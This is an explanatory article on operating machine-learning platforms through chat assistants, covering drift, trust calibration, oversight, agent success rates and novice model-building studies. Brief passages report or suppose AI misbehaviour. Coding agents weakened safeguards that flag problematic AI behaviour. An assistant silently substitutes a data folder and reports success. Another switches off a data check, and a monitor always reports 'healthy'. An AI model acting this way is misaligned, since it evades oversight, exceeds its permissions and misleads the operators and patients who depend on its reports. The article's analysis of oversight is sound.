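# Operating machine-learning workflows through chat assistants: user skill, reliance and human oversight

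## Machine-learning operations, chat assistants and the people who use them

Machine-learning operations, or MLOps, is the work of preparing data and training, deploying, monitoring and updating models for regular use. Teams usually do this work on a platform, a set of programs that stores data, runs training jobs and serves predictions. They control it through web dashboards and typed commands. Developers have recently begun to let people control these platforms through a chat assistant as well. The assistant is a language model that can call software tools, so a person can write "retrain the diabetes model on last month's records" and the platform starts the job. The operator is the person who directs the assistant and is responsible for what it does, whatever their skill.

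Machine-learning operations is a young field, and people use its name loosely. To define it, Kreuzberger, Kühl and Hirschl (2023), in *Machine Learning Operations (MLOps)*, reviewed 27 articles and interviewed eight practitioners. They place the field at the intersection of machine learning, software engineering and data engineering. They began by observing that many machine-learning projects never get past a demonstration. They argue that researchers had concentrated on building models and had paid much less attention to the systems and roles that keep a model running.

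### The life of one model

Suppose a clinic wants to predict which of its patients will develop diabetes within a year. It has old records of patients' age, weight, blood pressure and blood glucose, and knows which patients were later diagnosed. The clinic can train a model to predict the diagnosis, called the label, from the measurements, called the inputs.

A data scientist writes a pipeline, a fixed sequence of steps that the platform can repeat: load the records, clean them, set some patients' records aside, train a model on the rest, and evaluate it. A run is one execution of the pipeline with particular data and settings. Evaluation compares the model's predictions with the known diagnoses of the patients whose records were set aside. Overall accuracy can make a model look better than it is, because most patients never develop the disease. The data scientist therefore also wants to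 know the share of real cases that the model catches (its sensitivity) and the share of its warnings that are correct (its positive predictive value).

If the results are good enough, the platform saves the model in a registry, which stores each version with a record of the data and settings used to produce it. Once a version is deployed, the clinic's record system can send it a patient's measurements and get back a predicted risk. Careful teams begin with a canary release, in which the new version handles a small part of the traffic while they compare it with the old one. Because the registry still holds the old version, they can also restore it, which is called rolling back.

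After that, the team monitors the model for drift, the general term for changes in the data after training. *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* (Leung, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes covariate shift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Covariate shift occurs if a new housing estate brings the clinic hundreds of young families. If doctors adopt a lower glucose threshold for diagnosing diabetes, the same measurements lead to a different label, which is an example of concept drift.

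A large real case shows how hard a drop in performance can be to read. The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients a year on their risk of being in hospital or dead within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, found that the positive predictive value of the high-risk flag fell from 18.3% to 14.3% between the 2016 and 2020 scores, and they put the increase in false positives at 18,288. They saw no significant drift before the pandemic period. But the score is a percentile rank, so the algorithm flags the top tenth of patients every year however many fall ill, and over the same years the outcome itself became rarer, going from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%. The positive predictive value is

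sp / (sp + f(1 − p)),

where s is the sensitivity, f the share of healthy patients flagged in error and p the share of patients who have the outcome. Keep the first year's s (about 48%) and f (about 8.5%), put in the last year's p, and the result is already down to about 14.9%. So most of the fall came from the outcome getting rarer, and the model was catching nearly the same share of real cases as before. Retraining would probably do less about that than flagging fewer people.

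A drift alarm also doesn't settle whether a model has become unsafe. Leung and colleagues trained a model on glucose-sensor readings from adults with type 1 diabetes to predict low blood glucose within the hour. When glucose swung widely, the inputs differed more from the training data than in any other group, after adjustment for sample size, yet the model caught more of the lows. In periods when glucose stayed high (some people eat extra carbohydrate before a busy day to avoid a low), a common summary score rose while the share of lows caught fell.

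Some apparent drift is a fault in the data. For example, if the clinic's laboratory switches from reporting glucose in milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre, a reading of 126 arrives as 7. Kreuzberger and colleagues give a broken sensor as an example of concept drift, and in their design, detecting drift can start retraining automatically. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, call such an event data corruption. The inputs have changed but the relation that the model should learn has not, so adapting to the change is "an error rather than a repair". Their distinction seems better for a clinic, because a model retrained on mixed units learns something false about glucose, and the right response is to fix the feed.

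The choice is harder when labels arrive late. The clinic must wait a year to know whether a patient it scored today stayed free of diabetes, so any complete accuracy figure describes predictions at least a year old. Checks on the inputs don't need diagnoses, so they can run the same day. In addition to retraining and rollback, Sadeghian and colleagues include the option of alerting a person and keeping the current model running, for cases where drift is likely but labels are missing.

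They turned these ideas into automatic rules and compared them with six other policies on 13 streams of data. They expected the rules to do at least as well as the other policies on every stream, but the rules did not. Where retraining took few resources, policies that retrained often scored higher, and removing the canary stage raised the overall score on 11 of the 13 streams. Even on the stream with deliberately corrupted inputs, the rules did worse than policies that simply retrained. However, the scoring treated all errors alike, whereas a clinic would not treat a missed case the same as a needless blood test. No rule seems to remove the need for someone to judge the cause and the consequences, and a chat assistant lets whoever is typing make that judgement in one sentence.

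### What an assistant adds to dashboards and commands

A dashboard displays a fixed set of figures, and the operator has to know which page to open and what the figures mean. A command line can do nearly everything the platform can, but only for those who know the commands. In *Towards Conversational AI for Human-Machine Collaborative MLOps*, Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2025) built a demonstration assistant, Swarm Agent, for people who have trouble with both: subject experts who struggle with the platform, and data scientists who have never managed servers. A user can ask why the latest diabetes run failed, and the assistant fetches the logs, picks out what looks relevant and explains it in ordinary words. It can also gather material from several places, such as run histories, stored results and documentation, and it can start a run or change a setting.

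A drawback of chat assistants is that they interpret both the operator's requests and the platform's output. A typed command does what its text specifies, right or wrong, whereas a request to "use the latest data" leaves the assistant to choose which data. The assistant also selects what to report from the platform's output, so the operator may read a clear and fluent account of a run without seeing a figure that should have worried them.

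### Who is a beginner, and at what

Kreuzberger and colleagues list seven roles in an MLOps team, from the business stakeholder who sets the goal to the engineer who keeps the infrastructure running. In *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025) observe that one person rarely has all the skills such work requires, and that many teams don't either. Three kinds of knowledge matter most for someone using a chat assistant: domain expertise (what the data describe), machine-learning expertise (how to build and test models) and operations expertise (the systems that run the models).

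Consider three people at the clinic on the Monday when the glucose units change. The platform engineer, who knows neither the disease nor the statistics, sees healthy servers and a drift alarm. Retraining is the textbook answer to drift, so she might well ask the assistant to retrain. The data scientist cannot administer a server, but he looks at the glucose column, sees that its average has collapsed overnight and suspects a fault. The clinician, who knows the patients, recognises a glucose of 7 at a glance as an ordinary value in the other unit. (A current language model would probably recognise it too, if it looked at the values. Whether it looks depends on the request and on the tools it has.)

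The same clinician can miss a problem on another day. In the data of Leung and colleagues, low glucose followed fewer than 5% of readings, so a program that always predicted "no low" would be right more than 95% of the time. If the assistant reports 95% accuracy, the data scientist will ask about sensitivity, but the clinician may be satisfied with the figure. The data scientist may approve a restart without realising that it will interrupt predictions during surgery hours, or may roll back the model but leave the newer data-cleaning code in place, a mistake the engineer would have caught. But to the engineer, a run that finishes without an error message looks like a success even if the model it produces is useless.

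Calling any of the three a novice or an expert is therefore not much use unless we specify the skill. Studies often use these labels without doing so, usually basing them on years of programming.

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use of ChatGPT. They treat subject knowledge and prior experience with AI tools as separate influences on trust. They treat AI literacy, the ability to judge how such tools work and where they fail, as something that lets people rely less on trust. Among participants who used such tools, 82% already knew that language models can produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. But people also need subject knowledge to recognize a particular falsehood, so a clinician and a data scientist still need each other's expertise. The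 survey relies on self-reports, so it can't show whether participants' trust was well placed.

### Trust, reliance and oversight

The vocabulary for these problems comes from research on autopilots, ships and factories. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring properly. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. False alarms are more likely when designers ignore how rare the condition is. For example, more than four in five flags from the veterans' algorithm were false even in its best years. Abuse is when designers and managers automate whatever they can without regard for human performance and leave people the remaining tasks.

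In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust from reliance. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which with a chat assistant means accepting, changing or rejecting an answer. Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because workload, time and self-confidence also affect what people do. A clinician with a full waiting room may act on an answer she only half believes, and an engineer who trusts the assistant may still type the command himself because that is quicker.

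Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See add two refinements that are useful for chat assistants. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. An assistant might be almost flawless at listing yesterday's runs but much weaker at explaining why accuracy fell. Both answers appear in the same window in the same confident prose, and an operator whose trust has low specificity will extend their trust in the list to the explanation.

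To oversee an assistant, people must be able to see what it is doing, judge it, and approve, stop or reverse it. Lee and See write that trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. As an example of how this fails, they cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. The crew had the authority to intervene the whole time. An operator who can stop an assistant but cannot tell when something is wrong is in a similar position.

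### The evidence, and what stands in for it

There is very little direct evidence on people operating models through chat. Fatouros and colleagues showed their assistant answering sample questions and left user studies for later. There have also been few systems to study. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 45 data science agents and found that most neglected deployment and monitoring and that over 90% had no explicit trust and safety mechanisms.

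*How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (Nakamura and Eguchi, 2026) is perhaps the closest study to machine-learning operations. Nakamura and Eguchi gave a chatbot to 105 engineers who were building and running a large demonstration network, and 68.1% of the ratings were positive. The engineers were doing real work, but they rated answers only when they got round to it, and an answer can seem helpful and still be wrong. Evidence on most questions has to come from four other settings.

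Automated model-building is closely related to machine-learning operations. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management*, Yao, Zhang and Huang (2025) had 15 people build image and text classifiers, once through chat and once by writing code. The chat version took about half as long on average. The requests resemble what a clinician or data scientist would type. But the task ended once the classifier worked, so nobody had to maintain a model or undo a bad deployment. In addition, 73% of the participants already knew Python. The language models were of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, so the error rates are weak evidence about assistants in late 2026.

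Analysts who use AI agents, like operators reading a pipeline's history, have to follow a long chain of automated steps and find the wrong one. *MUSE* (2026) describes a tool that reorganises an agent's steps so that people can question and revise them. In a user study, the tool seemed to increase confidence and trust, but many of the participants were not professional developers, and more trust is an improvement only if the agent was reliable enough to justify it. Analysts can also usually discard a bad analysis and start again, which is harder once a clinic has acted on a prediction.

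Coding agents resemble MLOps assistants most in what they can do, because both issue commands that change real systems, often after asking permission. But users can check a coding agent's work unusually quickly. A programmer can read the changed lines and run the tests within minutes, whereas the clinic may wait a year for its labels.

Experiments on AI advice give the cleanest measurements of reliance because the experimenter knows the right answer to every question and can count how often people accept bad advice or reject good advice. Hardly anyone can do this on a live platform. But participants typically answer separate questions about matters they aren't responsible for, and their mistakes don't affect any patient or server.

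## What happens between a chat request and a pipeline run

A language model only produces text, so other programs have to turn that text into commands, run them on the platform and return the results. Fatouros and colleagues describe these programs for Swarm Agent, their April 2025 demonstration assistant, in enough detail to follow a request most of the way through. Swarm Agent controls Kubeflow, an open-source platform that runs pipelines across a cluster of machines.

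### The parts of Swarm Agent

When a user signs in, Swarm Agent retrieves the Kubeflow workspace they belong to, the storage folders they may open and the credentials they need to start pipelines. Every later command in the session uses those permissions, so a clinician who can't open the hospital's payroll folder can't reach it through the assistant either.

Swarm Agent also stores the messages of each session. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program has to supply the earlier conversation every time. Without it, the model could not interpret a request such as "run it again with more test data".

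A language model infers what the user wants, picks out details such as names, dates and settings, and writes a tool call, a structured command that names a function and the values to pass to it. A dispatcher then finds the code for that function and runs it. The demonstration used a model from OpenAI, but any model that can issue tool calls would work.

The functions come in three groups, which Fatouros and colleagues call agents. The pipeline agent can search for pipelines, read their settings, start runs and check their progress. The storage agent finds datasets and saved results, including accuracy figures and charts. The documentation agent searches technical manuals. An indexing program has already split the manuals into passages and given each passage a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. The agent retrieves the five passages closest to the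 question. Retrieval helps most with pipelines an organisation wrote for itself, because they won't have been in the language model's training data.

The result of a tool call goes back to the language model before the user sees anything. The model can then make another call or write an answer, so one sentence from the user can set off a series of commands. In one of the example dialogues, a user asks what settings a pipeline accepts. The first call returns the pipeline's identifier and versions but no settings, so the model makes a second call to get them before replying.

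Fatouros and colleagues wrote their own connections to Kubeflow and to the storage service. Rahman and colleagues describe a more general option, the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting language models to outside tools and data. It saves developers from building a separate connection for every pairing of model and tool, but the model still calls a tool, receives the result and makes further calls in much the same way.

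### From message to run

Fatouros and colleagues list "Run a new experiment using sigmoid kernel" among the supported requests. They don't include a dialogue for it, so the steps below are reconstructed from the functions they describe.

The request concerns a pipeline that trains a support vector machine, a type of model that separates patients into two groups by finding a boundary between them. The kernel is a formula for how alike two patients are, and it determines what shapes the boundary can take. If x and y are the measurements of two patients, the pipeline's usual kernel, called rbf, is

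exp(−γ‖x − y‖²),

which depends only on the distance between them. The sigmoid kernel is

tanh(γ x·y + r),

where x·y multiplies the two patients' measurements pair by pair and adds up the products. The constants γ and r are settings that someone has to choose. The request should then go through these steps:

1. The program adds the message to the session history and sends the conversation to the language model, along with descriptions of the available functions.
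2. The model infers that the user wants to train a model again with a different kernel. The example dialogues feature two diabetes pipelines, and the other one trains a decision tree, which has no kernel, so the support vector machine is the obvious choice.
3. The pipeline agent finds the pipeline's identifier and reads its settings. By default, it sets aside 30% of patients for testing, uses the number 42 to seed the random split, sets a penalty called C to 1, and uses the rbf kernel.
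4. The pipeline agent creates an experiment, which in Kubeflow is a named group of runs, or uses an existing one.
5. The model writes the call that starts the run. It contains the pipeline, the experiment, a name for the job and the one changed setting, and Kubeflow fills in the rest from the defaults.
6. Kubeflow accepts the job, and the assistant can report that the run has started. The pipeline then loads the data, splits it, rescales the measurements, trains the model, evaluates it and saves the results.
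7. When the user asks how it went, the assistant fetches the run's status from Kubeflow and the accuracy figures from storage, and summarises them.

Someone using the command line would have had to find the identifier and write the call in step 5 themselves. This is tedious, but it would have shown them most of the relevant choices.

### Where errors enter

The assistant can misread the user's intent at the very start. To a data scientist, "a new experiment" usually means one more trial, but in Kubeflow it means a new group of runs, which may be empty. A beginner who uses the phrase may really be asking whether a sigmoid kernel is worth trying. Session history can also make a request ambiguous. If the user set C to 10 twenty minutes ago, the new run could keep that value, because the user seems to be building on earlier work, or go back to 1, because they asked for something new. Both readings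 are reasonable, and only the user knows which is right. Fatouros and colleagues list recovery from ambiguous instructions as something they still want to improve.

The assistant may also choose the wrong pipeline, and the pipeline's name may not reveal the mistake. The clinic in the earlier example wants to predict which patients will develop diabetes. The demonstration's "diabetes classification" pipeline uses a practice dataset that comes with scikit-learn, a popular programming library. All 442 patients in it already have diabetes, and the outcome is how far the disease progressed over a year, which the pipeline converts into two classes. A clinician who asked for "the diabetes model" could get neatly presented results about the progression of diabetes instead of the risk of developing it. The assistant's description of the pipeline mentions the dataset and the conversion but not what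 the two classes mean.

The user in the example chose one setting and accepted the defaults for all the others without seeing them. One of those defaults sets aside 30% of the 442 patients for testing, or 133 patients, so a difference of three percentage points in accuracy comes down to four patients. The list of settings omits γ and r, so both keep the values set in the pipeline's code. If the sigmoid model does badly, the user may conclude that the kernel doesn't suit the data, when they have tried only one untuned version of it. By default, Kubeflow also reuses the saved output of a step whose inputs look unchanged. If new records arrive at the same storage address as the old ones, a new run may still train on the old ones.

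A language model can misread a result even when every command has worked. One of the published dialogues may contain an example. A user asks which pipelines are available, and the function returns a total of 2 pipelines and 4 "available". The assistant replies that 2 are available. Fatouros and colleagues don't explain the counts, but if the function returned only the first part of a longer list, the assistant didn't mention the rest. In another dialogue, the assistant compares the errors of two models without mentioning that their test sets differed in size. Mistakes like these can affect the assistant's recommendations too, because Swarm Agent's designers also want it to suggest what to change next based on the results it reads.

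The fifth kind of error comes from a feature meant to make the assistant more robust. When a call fails, Swarm Agent gives the error message to the language model, which can ask the user for more information or try again with different values or another tool. Users would often want this, for example when the model has misspelled a pipeline's name. But if the user asks for a run on last month's records and the login doesn't give access to that folder, the model could switch to a folder it can open, start the run and report success. The chat software records the individual steps, so a careful user with a reason to check might find the substitution. Retrying can also duplicate work if Kubeflow accepts a job but its reply gets lost, because the second attempt starts a second run. That wastes some computing time when the job is training and could do more harm when it is a deployment.

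The login does not prevent any of these errors, because the user is authorized to do what the assistant does. Fatouros and colleagues also do not describe a step where the user must confirm a command before it runs.

The example dialogues can't show how often the errors happen. The user studies that Fatouros and colleagues left for later would measure usability and how efficiently people complete tasks. Those measures could miss most of the errors above, since a person who trains a model on the wrong records may finish quickly and feel satisfied. Language models have improved a great deal since April 2025, and a current one would probably be better at choosing functions and detecting when two counts conflict. It still can't recover an intention the user never expressed, and it can look up what the diabetes classes mean only if someone has documented them somewhere it can access.

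### How success varies with the operation

The best recent figures on how often agents complete work of this kind come from two 2026 OpenAI reports on how its own researchers use coding agents, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November). The setting differs from a clinic because the agents write code and run experiments on OpenAI's own systems, and the people directing them are mostly experts. But the work includes starting and monitoring training runs and repairing the infrastructure they run on, so it overlaps with machine-learning operations more than the work in most coding studies does.

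The table gives the November estimates reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The hours are estimates of how long a person would need.

| Work given to the agents | Completed without human intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% (1 August to 18 October) |
| Tasks of two to four hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
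| Tasks of four to eight hours | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
| Writing code for model inference and serving | 25% (1 August to 18 October) |

Agents succeeded at monitoring about three times as often as at writing serving code, the code that runs a finished model and returns its predictions. This may be partly because monitoring mostly involves reading. An agent watching a run can compare logs and charts with what normally happens, whereas serving code has to work with the rest of a complicated system.

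Neither figure transfers directly to the clinic. Serving code at OpenAI has to run some of the world's largest models efficiently for enormous numbers of users. Putting a small diabetes model behind a platform's existing deployment function is much easier, so 25% is probably far too pessimistic for that task. The 79% may be too optimistic because a training run's progress is visible within minutes or hours, while the clinic waits a year for its labels. It is also a single success rate, which doesn't separate missed faults from false alarms. If most training runs are healthy, an agent could score well by nearly always reporting that nothing is wrong.

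Other evidence from inside OpenAI suggests that agents are good at routine technical support. In its September report, OpenAI writes that several teams held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments, but attendance has fallen this year and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel have also declined. This shows that researchers now take their questions to agents, though not how many of the answers are right.

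Agents seem weaker at deciding what to do. High-level planning made up very little of their output in the September data. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' research judgement. The Rundown AI also describes an example from Anthropic with a similar division of work. Anthropic's model, Claude, diagnosed and repaired a broken pipeline, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

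### How far to trust the success rates

In October, agents completed half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, double the rate in March. Some of that rise may have come from researchers changing what they delegated rather than from agents improving. In a hypothetical case, agents complete 60% of simple tasks and 10% of difficult ones, and never improve. If simple tasks make up 26% of what researchers delegate, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise that share to 72%, the overall success rate rises to 46%.

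OpenAI acknowledges that changes in delegation may have affected the figures, but they seem unlikely to explain the whole rise. In September OpenAI reported that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks than before, which would tend to lower the success rate, and the models improved over the same months. The figures still partly reflect experienced users' sense of what to delegate, so a beginner without that sense should expect a lower success rate from the same agent.

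The outcomes are also estimates. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded for the September report, and updated the method for November. Judging errors would probably distort the rates without reversing the main pattern. If the judge misjudged one in ten successes and one in ten failures, a true success rate of 86% would appear as 79%, and a true rate of 19% would appear as 25%. The real gap between monitoring and serving code would then be wider than reported. The gap would be narrower if the judge was too lenient on monitoring in particular, for instance by accepting an agent's report that a run was healthy.

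The September figures exclude tasks whose outcome the judge could not determine. If a fifth of all tasks were excluded and agents succeeded at 60% of the rest, the success rate for all tasks could be anywhere from 48% to 68%. The exclusions probably aren't random, because it is much easier to establish whether a job started than whether an explanation for a drop in accuracy was correct. The figures are therefore likely to underrepresent requests for explanations, which are the requests operators would most like to know about.

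More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data involved at least one human intervention. This figure can't be combined with the November figures, which use a different method and count only tasks completed without intervention, but it shows how much success can depend on the person in charge. An intervention might be a small clarification, or it might rescue a task that was going badly. OpenAI's researchers can often recognise when an agent has taken a wrong turn. The clinician might miss it and let the agent continue, and the task would then fail or only appear to succeed.

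An assistant can also cause damage while completing a task. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An assistant helping someone operate a clinic's models would create a smaller version of the same problem if it fixed a failed run by switching off a data check.

### What benchmarks add

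Benchmarks avoid some of these difficulties because every model gets the same tasks and a program checks the results. Terminal-Bench, a useful benchmark for system operations, gives an agent a command line and a task. Its published results for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, cover five attempts at each task. The agent succeeded in all five attempts at setting up a service around an existing language model and all five at configuring a mailing-list server. It succeeded in four attempts at building a small data-storage service, two at a statistical sampling task, and none at installing Windows 3.11.

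The results are uneven, which an average would hide, and the difficult tasks aren't always the ones a beginner would expect. The perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because an agent that succeeds 87% of the time will get five out of five in about half of all such trials. That agent would still fail about one time in eight, which is tolerable for a practice exercise but not for a change to a live medical system. Still, the model-serving task is closer to what a clinic needs than OpenAI's own serving code is, and an older model completed it every time.

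METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has a suite of software tasks that includes machine-learning engineering. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. Both are now out of date. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were still growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

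The measurement problem was already serious in the spring, when the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't to locate the horizon between them. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

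A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to what an operator can safely hand over. METR's method assumes that success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. One way to write this is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h the 50% horizon and β how steeply success falls. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of three hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. The value of β here is an assumption, and nobody should rely on the curve so far from the middle. But it illustrates how an assistant can handle a day's work half the time and still be unreliable on quite short jobs, if the operator needs it to be right nearly always.

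Real work seems to be harder for AI models than benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) compared the lengths of tasks that models can complete with 80% success. He projected that the best models would reach 26.7 hours on benchmarks at the start of September, 133 times his central estimate from OpenAI's internal data, which works out to about 12 minutes. When he compared the same models, the ratio was still 33. He derived the benchmark figures from a general index of model ability rather than from direct tests, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but better estimates probably wouldn't eliminate such a large gap.

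Some of the gap may come from faults in the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, that found about 30% of its tasks to be broken. A faulty test can reject a correct solution or accept a wrong one, so such faults could raise or lower a score. Naam gives more weight to the choice of tasks. Benchmark designers need jobs that a program can mark as passed or failed, and much real work can't be marked that way. A program can check that a service returns predictions, but it would have much more trouble checking whether an assistant was right to blame a fall in accuracy on a change of laboratory units, or whether retraining was a sensible response. Rahman and colleagues found a similar limit in the benchmarks for data science agents, which covered only narrow parts of the work between defining a problem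 and monitoring a deployed model.

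## What beginners achieve with an assistant, and what they miss

Suppose the clinician from the earlier example, who has never trained a model, uploads a spreadsheet of old records to a chat assistant. Recent experiments suggest that she could have a working model in about ten minutes, but that she might well not know whether it was any good.

The most direct evidence comes from Starkova and Howley (2026), in *CoAutoML*. They built an assistant for people with no background in machine learning and tested it on 16 self-described novices. Thirteen had little or no coding experience, and the other three had some or a lot. The participants rated their ability to describe how models are trained and tested at a median of 1.5 on a scale of 1 to 5.

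### Describing a task without the vocabulary

Before anyone saw CoAutoML, the participants filled in a form. It asked for the information that an existing tool, Text-to-AutoML, needs before it can write the code for a model: the input data, the output, the objective, the files and the evaluation metric. The metric is the number that measures how well predictions match the truth. For house prices, the model answer was the root-mean-square error,

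√( (1/n) Σ (predicted price − actual price)² ),

where n is the number of houses. Squaring the errors makes one large miss count for more than several small ones.

None of the 16 participants named a correct metric. One wrote about how close the result comes to "an expected average", and another answered the question about the output with "A number?". Starkova and Howley conclude that novices can't use existing tools of this kind. The form supports a slightly narrower conclusion, because nobody ran Text-to-AutoML. The participant who wrote about closeness had roughly the right idea but no name for it, which a language model can easily supply. A different participant wavered between predicting a house's price and predicting its "viability" as an investment, a choice only that person could make.

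### How CoAutoML leads a user to a model

CoAutoML puts a chat window beside a panel of steps that open one at a time. The user uploads a table, and the assistant drafts a few plain-language assumptions about each column, which the user can edit or delete. The user then writes at least two test cases, each a set of input values with the output the user expects. In Starkova and Howley's example, a farmer enters a type of fertiliser and a nitrogen level of 85, and expects a crop yield of 3.6.

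The assistant uses these cases to infer what the user wants to predict, which columns matter and which metric to use, a specification that the participants could not write themselves. It describes the plan in a sentence and asks the user to confirm it. Text-to-AutoML then writes and runs the code, and the model's prediction for each test case (3.58 for the farmer) appears next to the expected value.

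The idea of using test cases this way comes from Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018), who proposed the design in *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* but did not build it. They had found that people without formal training think of a model as something that turns inputs into outputs, so concrete examples should make more sense to them than statistics.

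Starkova and Howley's participants watched a five-minute video and then worked on one of four practice datasets, each with a set goal. The median time from uploading the data to a first model was 9 minutes 50 seconds. A system error ended one session without a model, and two people needed help deleting an empty test case. The software also failed often, averaging 7.2 attempts per session on the student records before its data-preparation code passed the checks. Participants didn't have to fix these failures, whereas someone learning to program would have had to work through every error message. However, the checks tested only whether the code ran, not whether it prepared the data sensibly.

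### Confidence and the quality of the models

At the end, participants rated their confidence in doing machine-learning tasks on their own with the tool, and the median was 6 out of 7. Their median rating for how aware they were of the AI's analysis process was only 3. The models they had built varied widely.

| What participants had to predict | Models counted | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Species of iris flowers | 4 | accuracy 1.00 |
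| Students' letter grades | 4 | accuracy 0.39 |
| California house prices | 2 | mean absolute error $1.47 million |
| House prices in a smaller dataset | 4 | mean absolute error 5.96 (no unit given) |

The perfect scores are weak evidence of the participants' skill, since most methods do well on the iris data, a standard first exercise. The grade models had an accuracy of 0.39, so they were wrong about 61% of students. If five grades were equally common, random guessing would score 0.20, and 0.39 would be a real improvement. But if 40% of students got a B, always predicting a B would score 0.40, slightly better than the models. Starkova and Howley call the results non-trivial without giving this comparison. Accuracy also counts predicting a B for an A student as equally wrong as predicting an F.

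The average error of $1.47 million for California looks like a mistake. In the standard version of the dataset, which programmers load with scikit-learn's *fetch_california_housing*, prices run from 0.15 to 5 in units of $100,000, or from $15,000 to $500,000. The reported error is about three times the highest of these prices, while a program that answered $257,500 every time would never be wrong by more than $242,500. Starkova and Howley used a file from Kaggle, a website that hosts datasets, and they don't give its price range. If the file lists sales of very expensive homes, the figure could be right. Otherwise, either the unit is wrong or the models were useless. A participant with no knowledge of machine learning could have spotted a problem like this by comparing the error with the prices in the table.

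Starkova and Howley did not test whether participants with better models were more confident. They report one median for all 16 people, and they asked about participants' ability with the tool, not about the model they had just made. Perhaps the people with poor models were less confident, but groups of three to five would be too small to show this reliably. The participant whose session crashed rated their success at 3, against a median of 5, but a crash is easier to notice than a mediocre model.

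One participant working with the student records was supposed to predict a letter grade but built a model that predicted a numerical exam score, with an average error of 17.25. The assistant had instructions to get the user's agreement to the plan before training, so the participant probably had a chance to notice the mistake. This participant was one of the three with coding experience, so knowing how to program doesn't seem to prevent this kind of error.

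### What two test cases can show

Most participants wrote only the minimum of two test cases. The reported averages work out to 13 people who wrote two and three who wrote three. A model that is right 39% of the time will get two independent cases right about 15% of the time (0.39²). So roughly one in seven users who test two cases would see both predicted grades match the expected ones, even though the model is wrong about most students.

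The test cases may also be too easy. Under CoAutoML's instructions, the assistant should ask for two or three observations "from your data", but the model may already have trained on those records. If the software sets aside 30% of records for testing, as the diabetes pipeline in the previous section did, two records chosen at random will both be new to the model only 9% of the time. The clinician would learn more by entering data from patients who aren't in the spreadsheet.

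Three participants mistook the test cases for the training data. One of them said the model wouldn't be trustworthy without many more cases. The conclusion was sensible but the reasoning was wrong, because extra test cases would have given a better idea of whether to trust the model without improving it.

Yang and colleagues also expected non-experts to tend to pick only positive examples, and wanted the tool to warn about skewed selections and ask for negative ones. CoAutoML's published instructions to its language models contain no such warning. A clinician who entered only two patients, both with diabetes, and saw the model flag both could not tell whether it flags everyone.

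Test cases helped people think about their data. One participant said the evaluation figures meant nothing until the expected and predicted values appeared side by side. While typing in values, another noticed a student who had studied a lot and done badly. Test cases seem useful for getting a beginner to look at individual records, but two of them are a very poor measure of a model's performance.

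Most people read and corrected the editable assumptions, but four tended to skip them. Starkova and Howley say this did no harm because the columns were easy to understand. Skipping them could do harm at the clinic, where the assumptions about glucose are the natural place to record which unit the laboratory uses. The assistant drafts its assumptions from a sample of ten rows, so it could easily miss a change of unit elsewhere in the file.

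### Newton, a helper with a person behind it

Most of CoAutoML's participants couldn't program. *How to Support ML End-User Programmers through a Conversational Agent* (Arteaga Garcia, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) studied people who could program but knew much less about machine learning. Its review of 16 papers found six common difficulties: making decisions such as which algorithm to use, programming, explaining what a model does, preparing data, building the model and judging its quality.

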